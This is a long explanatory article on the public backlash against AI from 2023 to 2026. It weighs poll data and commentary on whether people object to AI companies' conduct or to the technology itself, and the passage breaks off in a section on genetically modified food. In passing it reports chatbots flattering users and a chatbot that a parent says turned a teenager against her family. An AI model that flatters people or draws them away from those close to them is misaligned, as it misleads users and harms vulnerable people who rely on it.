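# Is the public backlash against AI aimed at the companies or at the technology, and what difference does it make to policy?

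## What the backlash is, and how to tell the two objections apart

Public hostility to artificial intelligence has risen in the United States and other rich countries since about 2023, a rise journalists call the AI backlash. It shows in polls, protests, lawsuits and boycotts, and in local votes against data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. "AI" in this debate mostly means generative AI, which includes chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and programs that produce pictures, music or video on request. Hardly anyone now disputes that the hostility is widespread, but observers disagree about its target. Some think people are angry at how a handful of companies build, sell and use AI. Others think people dislike AI itself and would dislike it whoever owned it.

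### From 2023 to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and organised opposition followed within months. In May 2023 the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The group wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. Stop AI, formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, seeks a ban on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. Police arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

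These groups were small but feared something very large. In 2025 complaints multiplied and turned to matters closer to people's daily lives. *AI Backlash Grew Massively in 2025* (Wilkins, 2025) found discontent in small towns, classrooms, game studios and Senate committees. "Clanker", an insult for robots from the *Star Wars* games, became everyday slang. Residents also fought data centres. The tracking group Data Center Watch counted 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed that year (Entrepreneur, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, it counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026).

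In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who had a manifesto warning of human extinction. Some people online blamed "AI doomers", the critics' name for people who think AI may wipe out humanity. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, pointed instead to much broader anger that had built up over years about jobs, electricity and water, AI in war, and chatbots that families blame in court for teenagers' deaths.

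A month later students were booing graduation speakers who praised AI. In the case that spread furthest online, a crowd jeered when Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, called AI the next Industrial Revolution (Axios, *An AI hate wave is here*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on building data centres in New York, the first of its kind that any US state has enforced (WIRED, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

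Opinion is less uniform elsewhere. Axios cited Stanford data in which the worldwide share of people expecting more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported a 37-country survey in which people expressed a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general but were pessimistic about its effects on work and inequality.

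### One trend

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published on 18 August, gives the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 people in late June.

| Survey date | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
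|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Just over half of Americans now lean towards concern about AI, and fewer than one in ten lean towards excitement. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Since then the share leaning towards concern has stayed between 50% and 52%, a variation within the expected sampling error. By this measure, the public was about as worried before the boos, the firebomb and the New York moratorium as after them.

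Overall concern has stayed flat, but it has changed within age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. The most visible recent growth is among the young, which at least fits the scenes at graduation.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 survey question described "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. The current wording was in place by December 2022, when concern had barely changed, so the new wording cannot explain the later jump.

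Other polls show different trends, and whether the backlash is still growing depends a good deal on which poll one uses. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In YouGov polling cited by Axios, negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

### Two objections and a test

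A conduct objection is an objection to what companies do with AI. It would fade if they behaved differently or if someone else owned the system. A technology objection is an objection to what AI is or does, and it would remain under any owner and on any terms. A person who believes that chatbots weaken the mind holds a technology objection, even if they have nothing against software itself, because they object to an effect of the technology.

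One can tell the two objections apart with the change-of-owner test, which is to ask whether the person complaining would still object if a public library, a charity or a cooperative of its users ran the same AI system. One can also keep the owner and ask whether the person would object under fairer terms, with consent, pay, warnings or a share of the profits. The complaint was about conduct if it disappears and about the technology if it survives intact, though often part of it survives.

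If a chatbot harms a child, the parents may object that the company skipped age checks, set the program to keep a lonely teenager talking and ignored signs of danger. Much of that grievance would go if the chatbot were run by a children's charity that earned nothing from long conversations, limited the hours and kept a counsellor on call. But parents who think no child should confide in a machine that imitates a friend would object to the charity's chatbot just as much. Plenty of people have worries about AI that don't depend on who runs it. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), half of US adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 53% expected it to worsen people's ability to think creatively.

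The chatbot also shows a weakness in the test, because it is unclear whether a companion program with new safeguards is the same system on better terms or a different system. If any redesign counts as better conduct, the test will classify almost every objection to a product as an objection to conduct. The sensible approach is to define the system by what it basically does, here talking to a child as a friend would, and to treat settings, safeguards and price as the owner's choices. People will still disagree over borderline cases.

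The next example is a song made without a musician. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reported reactions to seven scenarios in which people learn that AI had a part in something. Reactions to all seven leaned negative, though many people gave no opinion either way. A singer may complain that a firm trained its music generator on her recordings without asking or paying her, and that the streaming service hides where the songs come from. Licence fees and labels would address her complaints. A listener may feel that a song is one person telling another something, and that a generated song isn't. Licence fees wouldn't address that objection. A session player who wasn't hired could have either kind of objection. If a musicians' cooperative owned the generator and shared the income with him, he would still object if he missed the playing rather than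 the wage.

The layoff is harder, because AI's role in it is often unclear. Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April 2026 and cited AI investment as the reason, according to The Next Web (2026). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 21,490 job cuts in the whole of that month to AI and automation, according to Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it*. That is fewer than the two companies cut in a single day, so the two figures must use different criteria for attributing cuts to AI. Boing Boing also reported that analysts suspect "AI-washing", which means crediting AI with cuts that have other causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic.

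The test gives a different result for each version of the story:

- Software now does the work. Put it in a firm that the workers own, and they might shorten the week and keep everyone's pay. Someone whom that would satisfy had a conduct objection. Someone who wanted to go on doing the job, and watches a machine do it, still objects.
- The company dismissed people to free money for AI spending. No machine has taken over the work, and the complaint is about an employer's priorities.
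- The company used AI as an excuse. Here there is no system to hand to a new owner at all, so the complaint can only concern conduct, even when the dismissed worker sincerely blames AI.

One person can hold both objections. The parents in the first case may want damages from the company and also want companion chatbots kept away from children, whoever makes them. A court award would meet only the first demand. Lists of reasons for the backlash also mix the two. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman named fear, hostility to data centres, the "tech broligarchy" and "enshittification", which is the decay of online services as their owners squeeze users for money. Better owners should ease the anger at oligarchs and worse products, but whether they would ease the fear depends on what people are afraid of.

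### Why the answer matters

Lawmakers need to know which objection they are answering. If people object to how companies behave, the natural remedies apply to companies, such as duties based on a firm's size or activity, damages for harm, taxes or a change of ownership. If people object to AI itself, those remedies are not enough, because a school, a ministry or a hobbyist can run the same kind of system, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its files. The law would then have to restrict certain uses, or the systems themselves, for everybody. Which objection people hold also affects how seriously those in power take a protest. Entrepreneur reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI blames "doomers" and negative media coverage for the hostility, which would make it a mistake that better information could correct. Better information does not help a resident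 whose electricity bill has gone up. A company can offer to cover the increase, as Platformer noted some now do, and then call her unreasonable if she keeps protesting. But the offer does not address her complaint if she objects to AI itself.

### What a poll can and cannot show

Most polls are poor at showing which objection people hold. Pew's trend question refers to "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" and mentions no company (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Someone who loathes OpenAI but enjoys chatbots may answer "more concerned than excited", and so may someone who would ban chatbots from every home. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, presented the August reading as the industry's failure to tell an attractive story. That may be right, but the Pew answers are equally compatible with a public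 that heard the story and disliked the product.

The answers a poll offers affect its results nearly as much as the question does. In October 2026 a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* offered no middle option, and 57% of Americans called AI bad for society while 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Gallup's survey in May let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% said it does more good. Most of the gap between the 42% and 9% who favored AI must come from whether the poll offered a middle option.

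A forced choice shows which way people with mixed feelings lean, but makes them look more decided than they are. A neutral option groups together people who are torn, indifferent or uninformed. It may also hide some conduct objectors, since a person who finds the tool useful but distrusts its makers has good reason to choose the neutral option. The direction of opinion does not depend on the format, though. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive answers in every one. Those results don't explain why people are negative, and what people are judging can change even within a single poll. When the ABC News poll asked about people's own lives rather than society, 50% said AI was good for them and 49% bad.

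Poll results also depend on who answers. Pew surveys a panel of people whom it recruits at random and questions repeatedly. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panel members approached for the June survey took part, but that the response rate is 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pollsters weight the results to match the adult population on known traits, but weighting cannot fully correct for differences that nobody has measured. People who avoid technology may well be less willing to join a panel that works mostly online, which would make the true level of hostility somewhat higher than the published one. Opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for, are worse. Roser excluded them, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel,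 the figure was 3%.

Headlines often rest on net favourability, the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one. This score cannot distinguish a subject that people hate from one that many have yet to make up their minds about. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by NBC News (2026), 26% felt positive about AI and 46% negative, a net score of minus 20 points. Donald Trump's figures were 41% and 53%, or minus 12. Gizmodo covered results like these under the headline *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency), and the article also ranked AI below Trump. But more voters in the NBC News poll disliked Trump than disliked AI. AI's net score was lower because fewer people liked it and more were neutral about it, 27% against 6% for Trump.

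Survey questions about particular uses of AI reveal more about people's motives than questions about AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, and the largest group, 99 studies, concerned AI in general. In studies of specific uses, people were warmer towards AI that supports human work, as in medical diagnosis, and cooler towards AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The review also found that trust in an institution can stand in for trust in the system it runs, so a patient's confidence in diagnostic software may be confidence in the hospital. To separate trust in the system from trust in the institution, a pollster has to describe one system, change only its owner, and compare the answers.

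## The case that people object to the companies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made that comparison as a thought experiment in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", in an interview that the blog Kottke excerpted as *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. Chiang thought people would fear new technology far less if the whole world ran like Denmark, with universal health care, childcare for everyone, free college and perhaps a basic income. Americans expect companies to use any new tool to cut costs by laying people off, and Chiang attributed those layoffs to the companies, since nothing in the technology requires them.

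Chiang claimed only that people in such a world could judge technology's merits and drawbacks for what they are, not that it would become harmless. His thought experiment also leaves private ownership in place, since Denmark has private companies too. A Danish clerk can lose her job to a program just as an American can, but she would lose less with it. So Chiang was testing the effect of fairer terms, and his argument works best for fears about income. A generous welfare state would do little to reassure someone who believes that chatbots weaken the mind.

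Chiang's words "best understood" show that he was interpreting other people's fear. On his account, a person can fear capitalism while sincerely saying that she fears AI, so the claim is hard to refute or confirm with a survey.

Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, thought the claim too narrow. He agreed that people ask too much about what AI can do and too little about who will decide how to use it, but he found the ways governments could use AI, and in many cases already had, just as frightening. Police forces, for example, don't answer to shareholders, so someone who fears their use of face scanning isn't objecting to companies. That person may still hold a conduct objection, because a more trustworthy owner might reassure them.

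Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, updated Chiang's argument with the example of an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could let a doctor spend longer with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the managers and the market they work in.

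Schneier and Sanders's division between technological and capitalist problems is less clear for faults in the software itself. They count mixing up facts as a technological problem and taking publishers' content and revenue as a capitalist one. Flattery is harder to classify. They blame it on developers who choose to train chatbots to please people, but one reader replied under the essay that it is inherent in a program built to predict the next words. If the reader is right, a charity's chatbot would flatter people too.

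Schneier and Sanders give an example of AI under different ownership. Swiss public institutions built a language model called Apertus on existing public computers, using hydropower and data whose licences allow this use. A music generator built the same way would answer the objection of the singer whose recordings a company took without asking. But the essay contains no evidence that people who resent ChatGPT feel any warmer towards Apertus. Another reader objected that nobody should have certain abilities, such as cheap and easy hacking, and that giving models away only spreads those abilities.

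### How the industry came to be feared

Chiang's argument could have applied to any technology of the past two centuries, so it doesn't explain why AI in particular has become so unpopular. Krugman tried to explain that in June 2026. He argued that the public doesn't always distrust what is new. A 1999 Pew survey about the internet found that Americans had extremely positive views of computers and technology. In 2015, 71% said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said a negative one. That goodwill had disappeared by 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Krugman blames the companies for losing it by doing harm through social media and letting products get worse.

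Krugman argues that AI companies then added fear to make money. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within one to five years. Krugman says such forecasts impressed investors and scared businesses into adopting AI before their rivals did, and that the companies were slow to realise the public was listening too. He quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the industry can't announce the end of white-collar work, call its product a possible weapon and then ask for all the electricity.

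The financial motive is Krugman's inference, and he cites no insider or document for it. Even if he is right, companies can cause a fear without being what people are afraid of. For example, a bookkeeper who read Amodei's forecast might now expect to lose her job. She got the idea from a man with something to sell, but she is afraid of what the software can do. As long as she believed the forecast, she would stay afraid even if a charity took over the software. Bad conduct by companies can lead people to object to the technology in this way, and an apology from the companies wouldn't remove those objections.

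Amodei rejects the charge that warnings caused the backlash. According to iFeng (2026), a Chinese news site summarising a WIRED article, the investor Gavin Baker also linked opposition to data centres with Amodei's public statements, and David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had stoked fear. Amodei replied on X on 15 August 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and suspect them all of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In his view, the causes go back decades and AI is only the latest instance.

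He also thought a cheerful advertising campaign would fail because most people now see the promise that AI will cure cancer as a deception. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work, and acknowledged that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

Amodei runs one of the companies under discussion, and his diagnosis suits him in some ways. He dates the distrust to before Anthropic existed, and he proposes that AI companies cure it by succeeding. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported the post alongside Anthropic's revenue, which had grown 14-fold in the second quarter. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that both Amodei and Altman had softened their forecasts about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. But Amodei also wrote that the industry's failure to deliver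 was "totally on us", which an executive who only wanted to flatter his industry would be unlikely to write.

Ma also reported Amodei's concession that AI tends by its nature to concentrate power, which fits the diagnosis badly. Amodei attributes this to scaling laws, under which models improve predictably as developers put more resources into building them, so whoever has the most computing power gets the strongest system. He thinks open-weight models only shift the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. If he is right, people who dislike AI because it makes a few organisations too powerful are objecting to a property of the technology, though rules might still restrain the organisations.

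Krugman and Amodei agree that distrust of the tech industry is older than ChatGPT, and Krugman's figures support this. They disagree about the effect of the warnings. According to iFeng, WIRED attributed the backlash mainly to changes AI is already making to jobs, schools, artists' rights and the towns that house data centres, rather than to the warnings or the undelivered promises. Those changes seem a more natural place to start, since few people outside the industry follow its chief executives closely. But WIRED's explanation doesn't settle whether people blame the companies for the changes or would dislike the changes whoever was responsible.

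### Using what one dislikes

The most direct evidence that the backlash is aimed at the companies comes from people's behaviour. In October 2026 Will Douglas Heaven asked in MIT Technology Review's *People really hate AI, so why can’t they get enough?* how AI could be both so unpopular and so popular. The head of a small AI company told him that its staff half-jokingly call their ambivalence self-loathing, and Heaven said he felt the same. He loves his job but not what the technology has become, which he describes as distorted by hype and impossible to escape. He concludes that people resent the companies' relentless efforts to push AI into every part of life more than they resent AI itself.

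Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Huge numbers of people use AI and keep using it.
2. Many of those same people dislike AI or expect harm from it.
3. People don't keep going back to a product that they dislike.
4. So their dislike must attach to something other than the product, and the companies that push it are the likeliest target.

Solid data support the opening step. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them every day. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%, although Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026. Reuters (2026) reported an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT passed one billion monthly app users worldwide in May, faster than any app before it. According to Newsroom America's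 *Media Monitor* (2026), Heaven also cites 950 million users for Google's Gemini in July and an OECD finding that over a third of adults in its 38 member countries had used generative AI in the previous three months.

It is less clear whether the users and the critics are the same people. In the February survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Since 51% of adults don't use chatbots, all of the pessimists could be non-users. Heaven thinks the two groups probably overlap, and the survey gives his view some support. Chatbot users are 49% of adults, so even if all the optimists use chatbots, at least two-thirds of users don't expect AI to be good for society. But many of those users could be undecided or expect equal amounts of good and harm, which is not the same as disliking AI.

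Age differences also hint that some of the people who use AI are pessimistic about it. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Gottfried and colleagues found the most pessimism among adults under 30, of whom 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. A pattern across age groups cannot prove that the same people both use AI and expect it to do harm, but it would be odd if hardly any did.

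Users have mixed views of the product itself. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots help their own productivity and only 5% said they hurt it, which suggests that most users find them useful. On creativity the balance was 21% to 11%, and on relationships it was about even. Although a billion people use AI, satisfaction is unimpressive. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI platforms scored 73 out of 100 on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, below airlines and mortgage lenders.

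### Use without choice

The argument is weakest where it infers that people like AI because they use it. Some people use AI because their employer expects it. In the February survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and Krugman argues that companies impose AI partly because financial markets reward them for adopting it quickly, whatever the results. Others use AI because it is built into services they already use. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and Krugman complains that Google offers no simple way to turn its summaries off. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, King's College London found that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

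Those who think the backlash is aimed at the companies can reply that people are complaining about having AI imposed on them. Devlin (2026), who leads the institute at King's behind that survey, writes in *Down with AI doom* that technology is "used by us, but it's also used on us", and that people are increasingly frustrated at having no say in it. This is an objection to how companies behave, since a company could ask first or provide an off switch.

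The claim that people's use of AI proves they like it conflicts with the claim that companies force them to use it, if both are about the same use. Both can be true only if people choose some AI freely and resent the rest.

Some evidence suggests that people object to the companies. Plagiarism Today's *Something That Gives Me Hope with AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into nearly everything it could and earned the nickname "Microslop". Yet only 17% of US adults use Copilot, while 44% use ChatGPT, which most of them had to seek out. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by the software company WalkMe, which Lichtenberg reported, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the job by hand. ChatGPT had a head start, and both groups may have found the imposed product worse. But if people mainly disliked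 chatbots themselves, it would be strange for the most popular one to be one they had to seek out.

Resentment at having AI pushed on people isn't purely about the companies' conduct either. Companies also added spelling checkers to almost every program without asking, and nobody protested. People mind having a technology imposed on them more when they already have doubts about it. In the King's survey, 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, largely over privacy and security, including some people who were positive about it. Better data protection might satisfy many of them. An off switch would be enough for people who only want to avoid AI themselves, but not for those who also object to others using it.

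### Use in spite of harm

People also use things they think are bad for them, or bad for everyone. In Noahpinion's *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, the economist Noah Smith finds many arguments against AI poor but accepts that social media on smartphones, which billions of people use, does serious harm. The journalist Kara Swisher, whom Lichtenberg quotes, compares AI to a Twinkie, an American snack cake, and doubts that anyone can make it taste like an apple. If she is right, heavy use of AI doesn't show that people approve of it.

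Heaven also compares AI with social media, and thinks that with AI consumers have more choice and politicians have more appetite to regulate. Someone who shares his view of AI could add that social media became harmful largely because companies designed it to hold people's attention. Krugman counts social media's harms among the reasons the public turned on the industry. So people could keep using social media and think it harmful while still blaming its owners.

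Boycotts are better evidence of what people object to than usage is, because a boycotter has to choose what to give up. The QuitGPT campaign against ChatGPT surged after OpenAI signed a contract in February 2026 for the US Department of War to use its AI in military operations. The campaign's supporters were reacting to one company's contract and could consistently switch to a rival chatbot, although Euronews (2026) counted the campaign among new anti-AI movements. It is harder to tell how many people act on such objections. Sensor Tower found that Americans who installed Anthropic's Claude app early in 2026 spent 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, a small change that could have nothing to do with the contract.

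Even with the comparison to social media, the view that people object to the companies doesn't easily explain one kind of user. A student might believe that chatbots are making her a worse writer but use one anyway, because her classmates do and the grades are relative. She chose the program freely and it does what she wants, yet she might also vote to keep it out of every classroom. If her university replaced it with a free, nonprofit chatbot of its own, trained on licensed text, she would be in the same position.

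## The case that people object to the technology

Observers who think many people share this student's kind of objection point to three grounds for objecting to AI itself: certain work should stay with people, some uses of AI are wrong however much good they do, and a capable enough system is dangerous no matter who controls it. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

### Work that should stay human

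In April 2026 Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge, argued in his essay *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation* that AI does not have a marketing problem. He reasoned that so many people already use these tools that advertising cannot override their own experience. He cited a Gallup poll of Generation Z, the people born from the late 1990s on, who use AI the most. In a year, the share who felt hopeful about it had fallen from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%.

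Patel blames a way of thinking he calls "software brain", which treats the whole world as a set of databases that one can control by writing code. It works well in business, where companies own their data and repeat the same processes all day. In private life, however, an AI assistant becomes more useful the more of a person's email, calendar and messages it can read, so the industry asks people to rearrange their lives to suit the software. Patel considers this unreasonable and can't imagine a reward big enough to make it worthwhile. He concludes that people hate AI because "it flattens them".

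Changing who owns the assistant would address part of this complaint. Patel says that nobody wants constant surveillance, especially when it makes technology companies more powerful. An assistant run by a public library would not add to those companies' power, but it would still need access to people's email and calendars.

Patel also points to home automation, which Apple, Google and Amazon have spent over a decade trying to get ordinary people to care about, with little success. That shows indifference more than hostility. People have also welcomed a lot of automation, such as washing machines. Patel's title is therefore too sweeping, but people may still resist automation in particular parts of life.

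Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults to rate jobs drawn from a list of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated the same jobs twice, once with AI as it was and once imagining an AI that did the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

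About 12% of occupations stayed off-limits even with the better AI. The economics blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the scores for how morally repugnant people find using AI in each job, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while filing clerks scored 2.17.

These results count heavily against the idea that people dislike automation as such. They do support the idea that people object on principle to automating a small group of jobs that involve care, counsel or worship. In roughly 30% of occupations, people neither backed automation nor ruled it out on principle. Some of that resistance could be aimed at the companies, because the imagined AI was cheaper and the description, as reported, didn't specify who would keep the savings. It is also easy to approve of automating a job one doesn't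 hold, such as transport planning.

Friis and Riley distinguish objections about performance, which fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which don't. Both can be objections to the technology. A program that misreads a patient's form does so in a public hospital as well as a private one, so a patient who fears its mistakes will be reassured by a better program but not by a new owner. An objection to the technology can therefore be practical, and it can disappear without anyone changing their moral views.

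People often cite two questions from a March 2026 survey as evidence that the public wants humans to stay in charge. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 80% of 1,397 US adults would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would be willing. If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% on both.

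Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, took the answers about scans as a sign of distrust in AI, though they don't have to be. Respondents were told that the AI beats a human, but not that it beats a human and an AI working together, and a patient who trusts the software completely might still want a doctor to explain the result. Counted another way, 84% would let the AI look at their scan. The answers do rule out widespread support for keeping AI out of medicine altogether.

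The answers about the supervisor are closer to a refusal on principle, since the question doesn't mention errors or any company. People may feel that a boss ought to be someone who has been tired or had a sick child. But they may also have pictured an employer who wants to save a manager's salary and squeeze more work out of each shift. People might well have answered differently if Quinnipiac had asked about a scheduling program that the staff had chosen and could overrule.

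### Artists who won't use it

Professional artists show the strongest measured hostility. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 illustrators, designers, tattooists and others, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 85% never used it in their work.

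The 85% includes artists who refuse to use AI on principle, but also artists who tried the tools and found the results useless, and some whose clients forbid the tools, so it isn't an exact count of refusals. Several artists who did use AI did so because an employer or client pressed them to, which suggests that unwilling artists outnumber non-users.

The sample matters more, because the researchers recruited 343 of the 378 respondents online, starting from the social network of the lead author, who is also an illustrator. They presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace and did not pay anyone to take part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn in people with strong negative views. The figures are strong evidence about a committed community of artists, but weaker evidence about everyone who earns a living from images.

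Other surveys of creative workers found milder views. The music company Uppbeat questioned 1,792 musicians, video makers and other creators in early 2026. Only 6.7% found fully AI-generated work acceptable, but almost 60% were happy to use AI as an assistant, according to the music industry news site Hypebot. Adobe (2026) put 41% of creative workers in a "pragmatic middle" that is open to AI but not convinced by it. Adobe sells AI tools to these people, so it has an interest in finding them persuadable.

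The gap between 6.7% and 60% suggests that these people mind AI as the author much more than AI as a tool. Members of the public seem to make the same distinction. In the survey behind Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, many respondents complained that AI images reveal almost nothing about the person who posted them, an objection that applies no matter who owns the generator. They seemed more open to people using AI to carry out their own artistic ideas.

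Listeners have also become less interested in music made with AI. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported that their net interest fell from minus 13% to minus 20% between May and November 2025, according to the research company Luminate. It fell most among young people. If people were only wary of something unfamiliar, their interest would probably have recovered as the songs became common, but it declined over those six months.

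### Wrong whatever the benefits

Psychologists call an opponent "consequence-insensitive" if that person would prohibit something however great its benefits and however small its risks. They usually identify such opponents by asking people whether they hold this view.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, applied the method to four uses of AI. Most participants didn't oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would oppose it even if it proved beneficial. An early version of the paper reported this pattern for three of the four uses: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI. Participants' answers about the different uses were also correlated, so a single general attitude to AI explained them better than separate judgements about each use.

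A later version of the research added evidence from outside the questionnaire. The team analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that journalists wrote about AI in moral terms at least as much as they did about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers also gave earlier participants a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Participants whose moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The team had measured some of these scores more than a year before the task.

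A common doubt about surveys of principle is that respondents can express strong views without giving anything up for them. The participants in that experiment did give something up, if only a little. But people who moralise AI are a minority, despite how loud they are and how much the media covers them. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, stressed this when he introduced a follow-up essay, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*

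A more serious problem is that these results show how firmly people hold moral objections to AI, but not whether they object to the technology or to the companies. The researchers varied the benefits of AI but not its owner. Suppose a painter thinks image generators are theft because companies trained them on other people's pictures without asking. She may well say that the law should prohibit them however useful they are. Psychologists would classify her as consequence-insensitive, but she objects to what the companies did, and a generator trained only on pictures whose makers had agreed might satisfy her entirely.

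The single general attitude also has another possible explanation. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" has no fixed meaning, that people use it for methods, products, data centers and machines that don't yet exist, and that marketing has done much to make these look like one thing. If so, people who oppose "AI" in general may be reacting to a category that the industry helped to create. That reaction still affects how they vote and what they buy, and companies that applied the word to everything they sold have little reason to complain if people dislike all of it.

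In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found this kind of general hostility by accident. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents used the comment box to add what they felt the survey had missed, for example that AI was a mistake or would ruin the world. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned a teenage daughter against her family, and ended by saying they hated "everything about AI". Toscano and Stone didn't count the comments systematically, and people who write in comment boxes are rarely typical. But the parent's story shows how harm from one company's product can lead someone to object to every company's AI.

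In a better measure of opposition to one use of AI, the same survey found that 63% of voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, including 23% who would allow it in exceptional cases. The question named no company, so it covers companions offered by a children's charity as much as those offered by a start-up, though respondents may have had start-ups in mind.

### The precedent of genetically modified food

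Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues took their method from research on genetically modified food, which one of them, the psychologist Yoel Inbar, had also worked on. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans chosen to match the population in gender, age and income. They found that 64% opposed such food, and that 71% of those opponents, or 45% of everyone surveyed, were "absolutely" opposed.

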